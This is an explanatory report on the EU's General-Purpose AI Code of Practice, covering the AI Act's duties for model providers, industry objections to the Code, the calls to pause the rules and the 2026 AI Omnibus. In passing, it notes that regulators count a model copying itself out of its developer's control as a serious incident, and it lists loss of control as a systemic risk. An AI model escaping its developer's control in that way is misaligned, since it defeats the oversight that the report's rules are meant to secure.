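# The tech industry's objections to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

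## What the Code is and what signing it does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Trade groups, including the tech industry's CCIA Europe, objected that it put disproportionate burdens on companies and went beyond the Act. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported later in July that Meta would not sign. The Commission says in its published questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations".

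Who is right depends partly on what the AI Act already demanded of these companies before anybody wrote a code.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

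The European Commission's official online text, *Article 53*, lists four duties for providers. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluations, and give this to regulators on request. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular with rights reservations, or opt-outs, which are statements, often machine-readable, in which a copyright holder forbids the use of a work for text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, under a free and open-source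 licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act currently presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, gives providers of such models four more duties. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. In its guidelines of 18 July 2025, the European Commission (2025) interprets "serious incidents" to include the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying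 itself out of the company's control.

Article 55 of the AI Act devotes one clause to assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that clause contains no method for deciding whether a risk is low enough. The Code supplies this detail, so people can argue over whether it adds duties or only explains them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They need not retrain an old model where that is impossible, or where recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden, so long as they disclose and justify the gap. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended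 the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, did not change the August 2026 date for GPAI enforcement.

The Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, and for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

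### The three chapters

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures for meeting the two documentation duties of Article 53. The central tool is a Model Documentation Form. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Code by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the form covers the model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use, and separates what goes to regulators from what goes to companies building on the model. Providers keep the form for ten years. A company building on the model can ask for further information it needs, and the provider may have to answer within 14 days.

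The public summary of training content is not part of the Code, although Article 56 lists its level of detail among the issues that codes should cover. The AI Office wrote the template for the summary, and every provider has to fill it in, whether or not it signs the Code.

The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy, and much of it concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from websites. Signatories (providers that have signed the Code or one of its chapters) agree not to bypass technical protections, which Latham & Watkins reads as including paywalls, and to exclude known piracy sites. They agree to honour suitable machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. They also commit to safeguards against infringing output and to a contact point for rightsholders' complaints.

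*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the brief wording of Article 55 into a procedure. A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks and analyses them through evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release. It compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk further, for instance by filtering training data or monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with the analysis and its justification. The chapter also includes commitments on cybersecurity, responsibility for risk within the company, and deadlines for reporting incidents, which vary with severity.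 Latham & Watkins expects "significant administrative efforts" from companies that follow it.

### The drafting

*Article 56*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write its own common rules, binding on every provider, so companies that disliked the idea of a code had a reason to help finish one.

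The AI Office called for participants at the end of July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the writing, in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary that September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,000 stakeholders; the Commission's later questions and answers put it above 1,400, with over 1,600 written submissions. Three drafts followed, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first was 36 pages long and the second 66. By the third, the working groups had diverged so much that the Commission published their parts as separate documents. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late.

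Model providers had better access to the drafting of the Code than anyone else. The chairs of the working groups held dedicated workshops with them, while most other participants had only the plenaries and written comments. But the chairs did not need anyone's agreement. Unlike European standards bodies, which work by consensus, they could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, calling the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". That description is generous, given how little the chairs were bound by what participants wanted.

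### What a signature does

To sign the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and the European Commission confirms in its guidance on signing that a company may withdraw at any time. If the Code changes, signatories decide again whether to sign the new version.

In return, a signatory may rely on the Code to "demonstrate compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. This became possible on 1 August 2025, when the Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises on the Act, found the Code adequate. Keeping the Code's commitments is good but not conclusive evidence that a signatory obeys the law, and the Commission can still find an infringement in a particular case.

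A harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would offer companies more than the Code does. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The Commission describes the Code in its guidelines as a temporary tool until such standards exist. None existed for GPAI models when the Code appeared.

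The Code could also have acquired a stronger status. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Latham & Watkins write that the Code gained general validity through its endorsement in August 2025, but this looks like a mistake, since the finding of adequacy and the implementing act are separate steps in the Commission's guidelines. It was never clear what general validity would have meant for companies that had not signed. This may no longer matter, because the AI Omnibus, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), replaces the relevant paragraph of Article 56 with one that omits this power.

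Signing's more important day-to-day effect is on supervision. The Commission has committed to focus its monitoring of signatories on whether they follow the Code. A signatory therefore knows roughly what the AI Office will ask about, but it has also given the Office a detailed list of commitments to check.

The Commission also offered signatories some leniency in the first year, but its two sets of questions and answers differ on how much. In one, the AI Office "will not necessarily" treat a signatory that has not yet implemented everything as having broken its commitments. In the other, the AI Office will not treat such a company as having broken its commitments, or reproach it for violating the Act. The difference matters less now, because the Commission announced in both the guidelines and the questions and answers that full enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026.

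Signing can also reduce a fine, but it gives no immunity. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount. The Commission puts this less firmly in its guidelines, where it writes that it *may* treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances and if the company has implemented them.

### Signing one chapter, or none

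The Act only partly settles whether a company can sign some chapters of the Code and not others. Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limit itself to the commitments that correspond to Article 53. It does not cover a provider of the most advanced models that wants to sign only the safety chapter, as Elon Musk's company xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature, but states on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. The guidelines make this a general rule, so any provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of that chapter. In practice the Code works as three separate codes, although its text refers to it as one. The legal basis for letting companies choose is thin, but it is hard to see who would challenge it in court, since the companies gain from the choice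 and the Commission allows it.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define. The Commission expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. It also warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models throughout the models' life, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

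Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the working group that covered copyright, has called this arrangement "mandatory self-regulation". The phrase goes back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments resisted "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. A provider may refuse to sign the Code, but it must still meet the underlying duties and prove that it does, and signatories can prove this more easily. Peukert helped write the Code and is not a neutral observer, but his description fits the text of the Act on this point.

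How voluntary the Code is therefore depends largely on how the AI Office treats the gap analysis. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the comparison with the Code is only an example of what a company might submit. If officials accept a different method that achieves the same protection, refusing to sign mainly means more paperwork. If they treat every departure from the Code as a shortcoming, companies that refused to sign will end up following it anyway. Latham & Watkins thinks the AI Office may well expect comparable standards from non-signatories, but argues that holding them to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature.

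## Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

CCIA Europe published its objections on 10 July 2025, the same day as the Code. In CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), senior policy manager Boniface de Champris said the final text still put a "disproportionate burden" on providers and that key measures went beyond the Act's "agreed scope and objectives". He called the safety measures overly prescriptive, giving external evaluations as his one example. He said the copyright chapter had "worsened", with new measures on complaint handling, search engines and the development of new opt-out methods that fell outside the Act's remit. He also asked for more time and complained that the Commission's guidelines, which came out eight days later, were still missing.

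BSA (2025), the trade association of business software companies, was much milder that day. It welcomed better protection of trade secrets, more flexibility and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". It still had concerns about some provisions but did not name them. It also wrongly stated that the Code would become "binding" in less than a month, when only the Act's duties were about to apply.

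BSA and CCIA had asked for much the same things before the final text appeared. Along with eight others, they signed EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, a joint statement on the draft then in circulation. It objected to mandatory third parties in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting requirements, copyright measures outside the Act's scope, and unclear effects on companies that build on the models. BSA evidently thought the last round of drafting partly met these requests, while CCIA thought it fell far short. CCIA named four measures, each of which can be compared with the Act and with the third draft of March 2025.

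### Copyright

Article 53(1)(c), the Act's clause on copyright policies, requires providers to respect opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies". It does not mention complaints or search engines.

The complaint mechanism predates July's final version. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included it as Measure I.2.6, and the introductory note by Peukert and Castets-Renard traces it back to the second draft. Under that measure, rightsholders could complain that a signatory was not keeping its copyright commitments, and the signatory could refuse to act on complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive. The final version, Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, kept the mechanism as Measure 1.5 and added a commitment to act on complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint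 is manifestly unfounded or the company has already answered an identical one.

So CCIA was wrong that the measure was new, but right that it had become stricter. It also has a fair point about the Act's scope, because a company could have a serious copyright policy without a complaints procedure. But the addition is modest, because the procedure covers only breaches of the chapter's own commitments, and copyright claims still go to the courts.

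CCIA wrongly describes the search-engine provision as new and, in the phrase "specific requirements", as mandatory. The provision addresses publishers' worry that opting out of AI training will also hurt their pages in search results. Under Measure 1.3(5), signatories with a search engine "are encouraged" to take appropriate measures so that respecting an opt-out does not "directly lead to adverse effects on the indexing" of the content. The third draft also only encouraged this, but its wording was broader, stating that respecting an opt-out should not "negatively affect the findability" of the content. The change favoured search companies, because a page can stay in a search engine's index and still drop to the tenth page of results.

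Its complaint about opt-out methods has more substance. Measure 1.3(1)(b) commits signatories to identify and comply with machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt, such as those in a file's metadata. A method qualifies if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" through discussions that the EU is to facilitate. Under the March draft, signatories would only have had to make "best efforts" to do this. The commitment is now firm, although taking part in the discussions remains voluntary.

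COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, explains how this happened in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It reports that the chair long insisted on a firm commitment only for robots.txt, the one international standard available. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders both opposed this, and the drafters gave way in the final version.

A signatory therefore promises to follow methods that may not exist yet, and the Code does not say how many rightsholders or companies must accept a method before it counts as generally agreed. Agreement may take time. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that rightsholders dislike robots.txt but have not settled on a replacement, and that one researcher counted six other available standards. Critics can reasonably call this commitment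 vague, but it is within the Act's remit, since the Act itself requires providers to respect opt-outs by state-of-the-art means. EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out in any "appropriate manner", which may well cover more methods than the Code does.

Several changes that CCIA did not mention also altered what signatories promise:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
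|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | Make reasonable efforts to keep crawlers off sites that courts or authorities recognise as piracy domains | Keep crawlers off sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale |
| Infringing output | Make reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Implement "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing copies of training content |
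| Open-source models | No commitment to prohibit infringing uses | Tell users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited |
| Information about crawlers | Take reasonable measures to inform rightsholders, for example by publishing the information | Publish the information and offer automatic notice of updates |
| Datasets from third parties | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data's collectors followed robots.txt | No commitment |

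*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that the final chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance". That is true of most rows in the table, but it overlooks the last one. AI companies get a good deal of their training data from third parties, and the drafters removed the only commitment to check how those parties had collected it. According to COMMUNIA, the chair said that all categories of stakeholders had criticised the checks.

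### External evaluations

CCIA's case is stronger on external evaluation. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to having outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own evaluations. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they need expertise in the risk concerned and proper information security.

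The company must give evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators also need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

There are two exceptions. Under one, a company can do without outsiders if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the company must know it well. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario or have known features that materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor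 gains that do not materially raise the risk. A company's new flagship will rarely pass this test, because companies usually release flagships to beat their older models. This exception is more useful for smaller models and minor updates.

The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but still cannot appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not automatically block a release.

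Article 55(1)(a) sets out the Act's duty to evaluate models but does not specify who should carry out the evaluations. Under Recital 114 of the EU AI Act (2024), providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law, and they help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own.

The recital allows internal *or* external testing. The Code goes beyond the Act's wording by requiring both, unless a company qualifies for an exception that lets it rely on internal testing alone.

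Article 56(2)(d) gives the drafters a defence, since under it codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risk. Lawmakers clearly expected a code to be more detailed than the Act. One can also argue that outside testing is "appropriate" for almost any model that is more capable than its predecessors, and that the exceptions cover the remaining models. That is a sensible reading of the recital, but the Act did not require the drafters to adopt it.

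The Code's drafters adopted external testing knowing it was controversial. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, by bodies such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators. In March 2025 the think tank interface (2025) described mandatory external assessments as "fiercely contested" and argued they were vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes.

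OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use outside evaluators before releasing models, but evaluators often get only limited access. For these companies, the extra burden of Appendix 3.5 is probably mainly the access and time it requires them to give evaluators.

### Prescriptiveness and cost

CCIA also called the safety chapter as a whole "overly prescriptive". One of its clearest examples of added detail is incident reporting, which the joint industry statement had complained about. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

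- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company that reported a breach on the seventh day would miss the Code's deadline in all but exceptional circumstances, but might still have acted "without undue delay", as the Act requires. However, companies had asked for legal certainty, and a fixed deadline gives them more of it than the Act's wording does.

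Elsewhere the final text is less prescriptive than the draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final Code has ten, though Freshfields points out that the drafters mostly merged commitments and moved technical content into appendices. The draft also required signatories to meet the research organisation RAND's SL3 security level or an equivalent. Signatories now set and justify their own security goal.

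This last concession is limited because the goal must still cover attackers outside government, whom the glossary describes as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

Another law firm had the opposite concern to CCIA's. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says that the drafters "stripped back" the detail on what a risk framework should contain, and that this left "a lack of clarity".

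Whether the burden is disproportionate depends partly on its cost, but CCIA's statement, BSA's statement and the joint statement contain no figures. CCIA has made this kind of case before, when it funded a study that found significant compliance costs from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

Existing practice provides some indirect evidence. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen AI companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. They did not test the final wording, and a passage in a policy document does not prove that the company follows it in full or that doing so is cheap. Still, it is hard to argue that most of these measures were unfamiliar to the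 industry.

Cost alone would not show that a measure is disproportionate. Article 56 requires measures for managing systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. An expensive evaluation could be proportionate for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. CCIA's statement does not discuss the risks.

### The finding that the Code is adequate

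The European Commission rejects the whole objection, writing in its questions and answers that the Code helps providers meet their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The claim that the Code doesn't create or extend duties is defensible, because nobody has to sign. But the claim about burdens is not convincing for a company that signs and could otherwise have complied without outside evaluators or a complaints procedure.

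The Commission assessed the Code in a formal opinion of 1 August 2025, C(2025) 5361. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the Code had no formal performance indicators, but considered the reporting commitments good enough for now. The AI Board assessed the Code separately and agreed.

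These findings do not rebut CCIA's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 56, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, says that codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and the official assessment tested whether the Code does. A code could pass that test and still add duties that are not in the Act. The Commission was also assessing a text whose drafting its own AI Office had organised.

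The words "at least" can even be read as permission for a code to go further than the Act. The industry's best reply is that the same article gives codes a limited purpose, to "contribute to the proper application" of the Act, and a measure with no basis in the Act cannot do that. The search-engine clause would have trouble passing this test if it were more than an encouragement. External evaluations would probably pass because they are one way to carry out a duty in the Act.

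### The complaint that the Code does too little

A finding of adequacy is more relevant to critics who thought the Code fell short of the Act. On 30 July 2025 a coalition of authors, performers, publishers and other rightsholders rejected the Code, the guidelines and the training-data template. News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) argued that lawmakers had written the copyright provisions of Article 53 to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and that the Commission had largely ignored the people the provisions were meant to protect. The coalition called the result "a missed opportunity" and asked the Commission to revisit it.

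The removal of the dataset checks supports them. The Code no longer specifically commits signatories to check whether training data collected by others respected opt-outs, although copyright law still applies. But "largely ignored" is too strong, because the drafters made the opt-out commitment firm after rightsholders pressed for it.

COMMUNIA was also disappointed, but with the Code's approach to transparency. It correctly says that the Code only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy. But it exaggerates when it says the drafters dropped all commitments to public disclosure, since signatories do promise to publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs.

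Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports a similar complaint about safety from seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They wrote to Virkkunen, alarmed that the third draft had made assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary".

The final chapter partly accommodates the MEPs. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they must automatically treat only four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the MEPs could fairly say that the Code puts less weight on these than the Act does.

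Some of them protested again in July. A group including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Michael McNamara alleged that late changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk, the IAPP reported. Freshfields' comparison supports part of their claim. The third draft expected signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but the final Code drops this expectation for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

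The MEPs also objected to how the changes were made. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on it. Benifei nonetheless said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. In his view, the model providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

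## The demand for a pause and the Commission's refusal

Trade groups, several governments and dozens of chief executives had already asked the EU to postpone the rules that the Code explains before CCIA requested more time on 10 July 2025. They made these requests in the five weeks before the final Code came out. They mostly objected to the deadlines, though some objected to the AI Act as a whole.

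### The calls for a pause

Poland, which then chaired the meetings of EU ministers, raised the idea with the telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reports that Dariusz Standerski, Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act, meaning a new law that would postpone dates set in the Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU had already passed such a law for its rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence.

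The ministers were divided over a pause. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, wanted a two-year delay for provisions that did not yet apply. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because technical standards were late. Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen wanted a moratorium on all new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplifying the rules but not pausing them. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, as quoted by Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

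Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She also complained that the discussion itself was making companies less willing to engage with the rules.

The US Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, backed Poland the same day. Helzer and Torres (2025), who work for the Chamber, argued that the AI Office was not fully operational, that national authorities were underdeveloped and that the Code was late. They also wrote that the problem "isn't just timing, it's substance", because they considered the Act vague and believed it penalised the American companies that make most general-purpose models. A delay would fix these problems only if lawmakers used it to rewrite the Act. The compliance costs they cited, an initial €300,000 to €400,000 for a small firm, come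 from the rules for high-risk AI systems, not the GPAI rules.

The Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it has a sensitive use, such as in recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the rules for these systems, which are separate from those for GPAI models, were due to apply from August 2026.

In May, CCIA signed the joint statement published by EuroISPA, which only asked the Commission to allow "sufficient time to comply". On 26 June, as the EU's heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA asked them to have the Act postponed "until all missing elements are in place", and named the GPAI rules as crucial. It gave no end date, so the length of the pause would have depended on how quickly officials and standards bodies finished their work.

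The best-known appeal was an open letter on 3 July from European chief executives to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the GPAI duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk rules due a year later. They said companies needed time to implement the rules and the EU needed time for "further simplification".

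Reports differ on the number of signatories. Verdict, citing the Financial Times, gave 44 companies, while *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (Mukherjee, 2025) gave 45. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 50 organisations. The copy on the initiative's website has 58 names, six of them from associations or the initiative itself, so the list evidently grew after publication.

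Few of these companies make general-purpose models. Mistral does, and it later signed the Code, but the list also includes the supermarket chain Carrefour, the airline group Lufthansa and the sugar producer Südzucker. The high-risk rules probably mattered more to companies like these than the rules for general-purpose models.

### Did companies have enough time?

The industry argued that companies rely on official guidance to know how to comply, because the Act states its duties in general terms. If the guidance arrived just before the duties applied, companies would have to guess or risk breaking the law.

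The dates support the complaint about lateness. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, three months before the duties began on 2 August. The Code appeared only 23 days before that start date. The Commission's guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover followed on 18 July, with 15 days left, so a business that had modified another company's model may not have known until then whether it had any duties. The Commission did not confirm that the Code was adequate until 1 August, the day before the duties began.

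But the Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, almost thirteen months after the Code came out. The US Chamber, CCIA and the chief executives all left this out of their appeals, so a reader of the letter could easily have concluded that companies faced fines within a month.

Companies had also seen three drafts of the Code, the last in March, so de Champris was exaggerating when he said on 10 July, in remarks reported by the IAPP, that they were "left in the dark".

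*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) partly attributes the Code's delay to mounting criticism from American tech companies and the Trump administration. If this is right, some of the industry was citing a delay it had helped cause. It is hard to say how much of the delay this criticism explains, since the drafters also had many written submissions to deal with.

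The year without enforcement only partly resolves the complaint. A company releasing a new model in autumn 2025 still legally had to meet the duties straight away. That could justify a short postponement, perhaps equal to the ten weeks by which the Code was late, but it is a weak argument for a postponement of two years.

The case for delaying the high-risk rules was stronger, because companies were waiting for technical standards that did not yet exist and those rules had no separate year without enforcement.

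### The Commission's answer

The Commission turned the executives down the next day. At a press conference on 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because "we have legal deadlines established in a legal text" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*).

He was right about the law. The dates are in Article 113 of the Act, and the Commission cannot change them by itself. It has to propose an amending law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to adopt it. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that substantial revisions would take longer than changing a few words about dates. Even a bill confined to dates would have had to pass both institutions in the four weeks before 2 August.

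That explains why a pause on the GPAI duties was no longer feasible by July, but not why the Commission, which alone had the right to propose one, had not done so earlier. Zenner described the Commission in June as "heavily divided", with officials contradicting each other in the press. RCR Wireless reported that Virkkunen would decide on a pause by the end of August, which would have been too late to stop the GPAI duties from taking effect.

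Regnier's claim of "no grace period" was also a little misleading, because the year without enforcement was much like one. According to the IAPP, he indicated that the Commission was still considering delaying the Code's implementation until the end of 2025, but no such delay happened.

Outside the industry, some people opposed a pause because they doubted that it would stay temporary. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, accused the Commission of putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests". McNamara, one of the MEPs who later protested about the Code, found a delay acceptable but worried that the Act would lose momentum if the delay was long. The executives' letter gave such critics some grounds for suspicion, since it asked for the pause partly so that the EU could change the rules.

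### The AI Omnibus

Regnier had also said that the August 2026 deadline for the high-risk rules would stand. Four and a half months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, whose central measure was a delay to those rules. The law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* links the proposal to repeated complaints from industry and others about late standards and compliance costs. Virkkunen had already said in June that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act for this reason.

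Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers had separated the bill from a wider package on digital rules so that it would pass before 2 August. The bill entered into force on 27 July, more than eight months after the proposal.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay. The new dates give sixteen months for the first group and a year for the second, which the original Act would have covered from August 2027.

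The lawmakers adopted the industry's reasoning. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that late standards and the late creation of national authorities "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk rules. The lawmakers did not extend this reasoning to GPAI models, which would have been difficult because the Code had been available since the previous July and the duties had applied for almost a year. The Omnibus leaves Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 31 July that enforcement of the GPAI rules would start two days later, as planned.

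### What changed for GPAI providers

Providers of GPAI models did not get a pause, but the Omnibus affects them in other ways.

Lawmakers explain in its recital 41 that they removed the Commission's power to give codes general validity because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This should reassure companies that feared the Code would become binding, and disappoint any that hoped signing would one day give them firmer legal protection.

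It also gives the AI Office a larger role. The Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, even when the model and the product come from different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, such as law enforcement and border management. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot may welcome dealing with one regulator instead of many, but that regulator also has more power. For the systems it supervises, the Office can now inspect business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

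The most immediate change was to the marking of AI-generated content, which Article 50 of the Act requires from 2 August 2026. Makers of generative systems released before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, while systems released on or after it get no extra time.

The industry had wanted much more. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 10 April, fifteen associations including CCIA asked for a twelve-month delay covering both new and old systems, and for the same delay for the visible labelling of deepfakes. They repeated the previous summer's argument that a code of practice and official guidance were still missing.

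After the May deal, CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) complained that companies would have "almost no time to comply" and that the labelling code would probably arrive at about the same time as the rules. The Commission published this separate code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, on 10 June, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). That was 53 days before the rules applied, more than twice the notice companies had for the GPAI Code. CCIA's complaint was fair for new systems and for deepfake labels, but it overlooked the four extra months companies had to mark the output of existing products.

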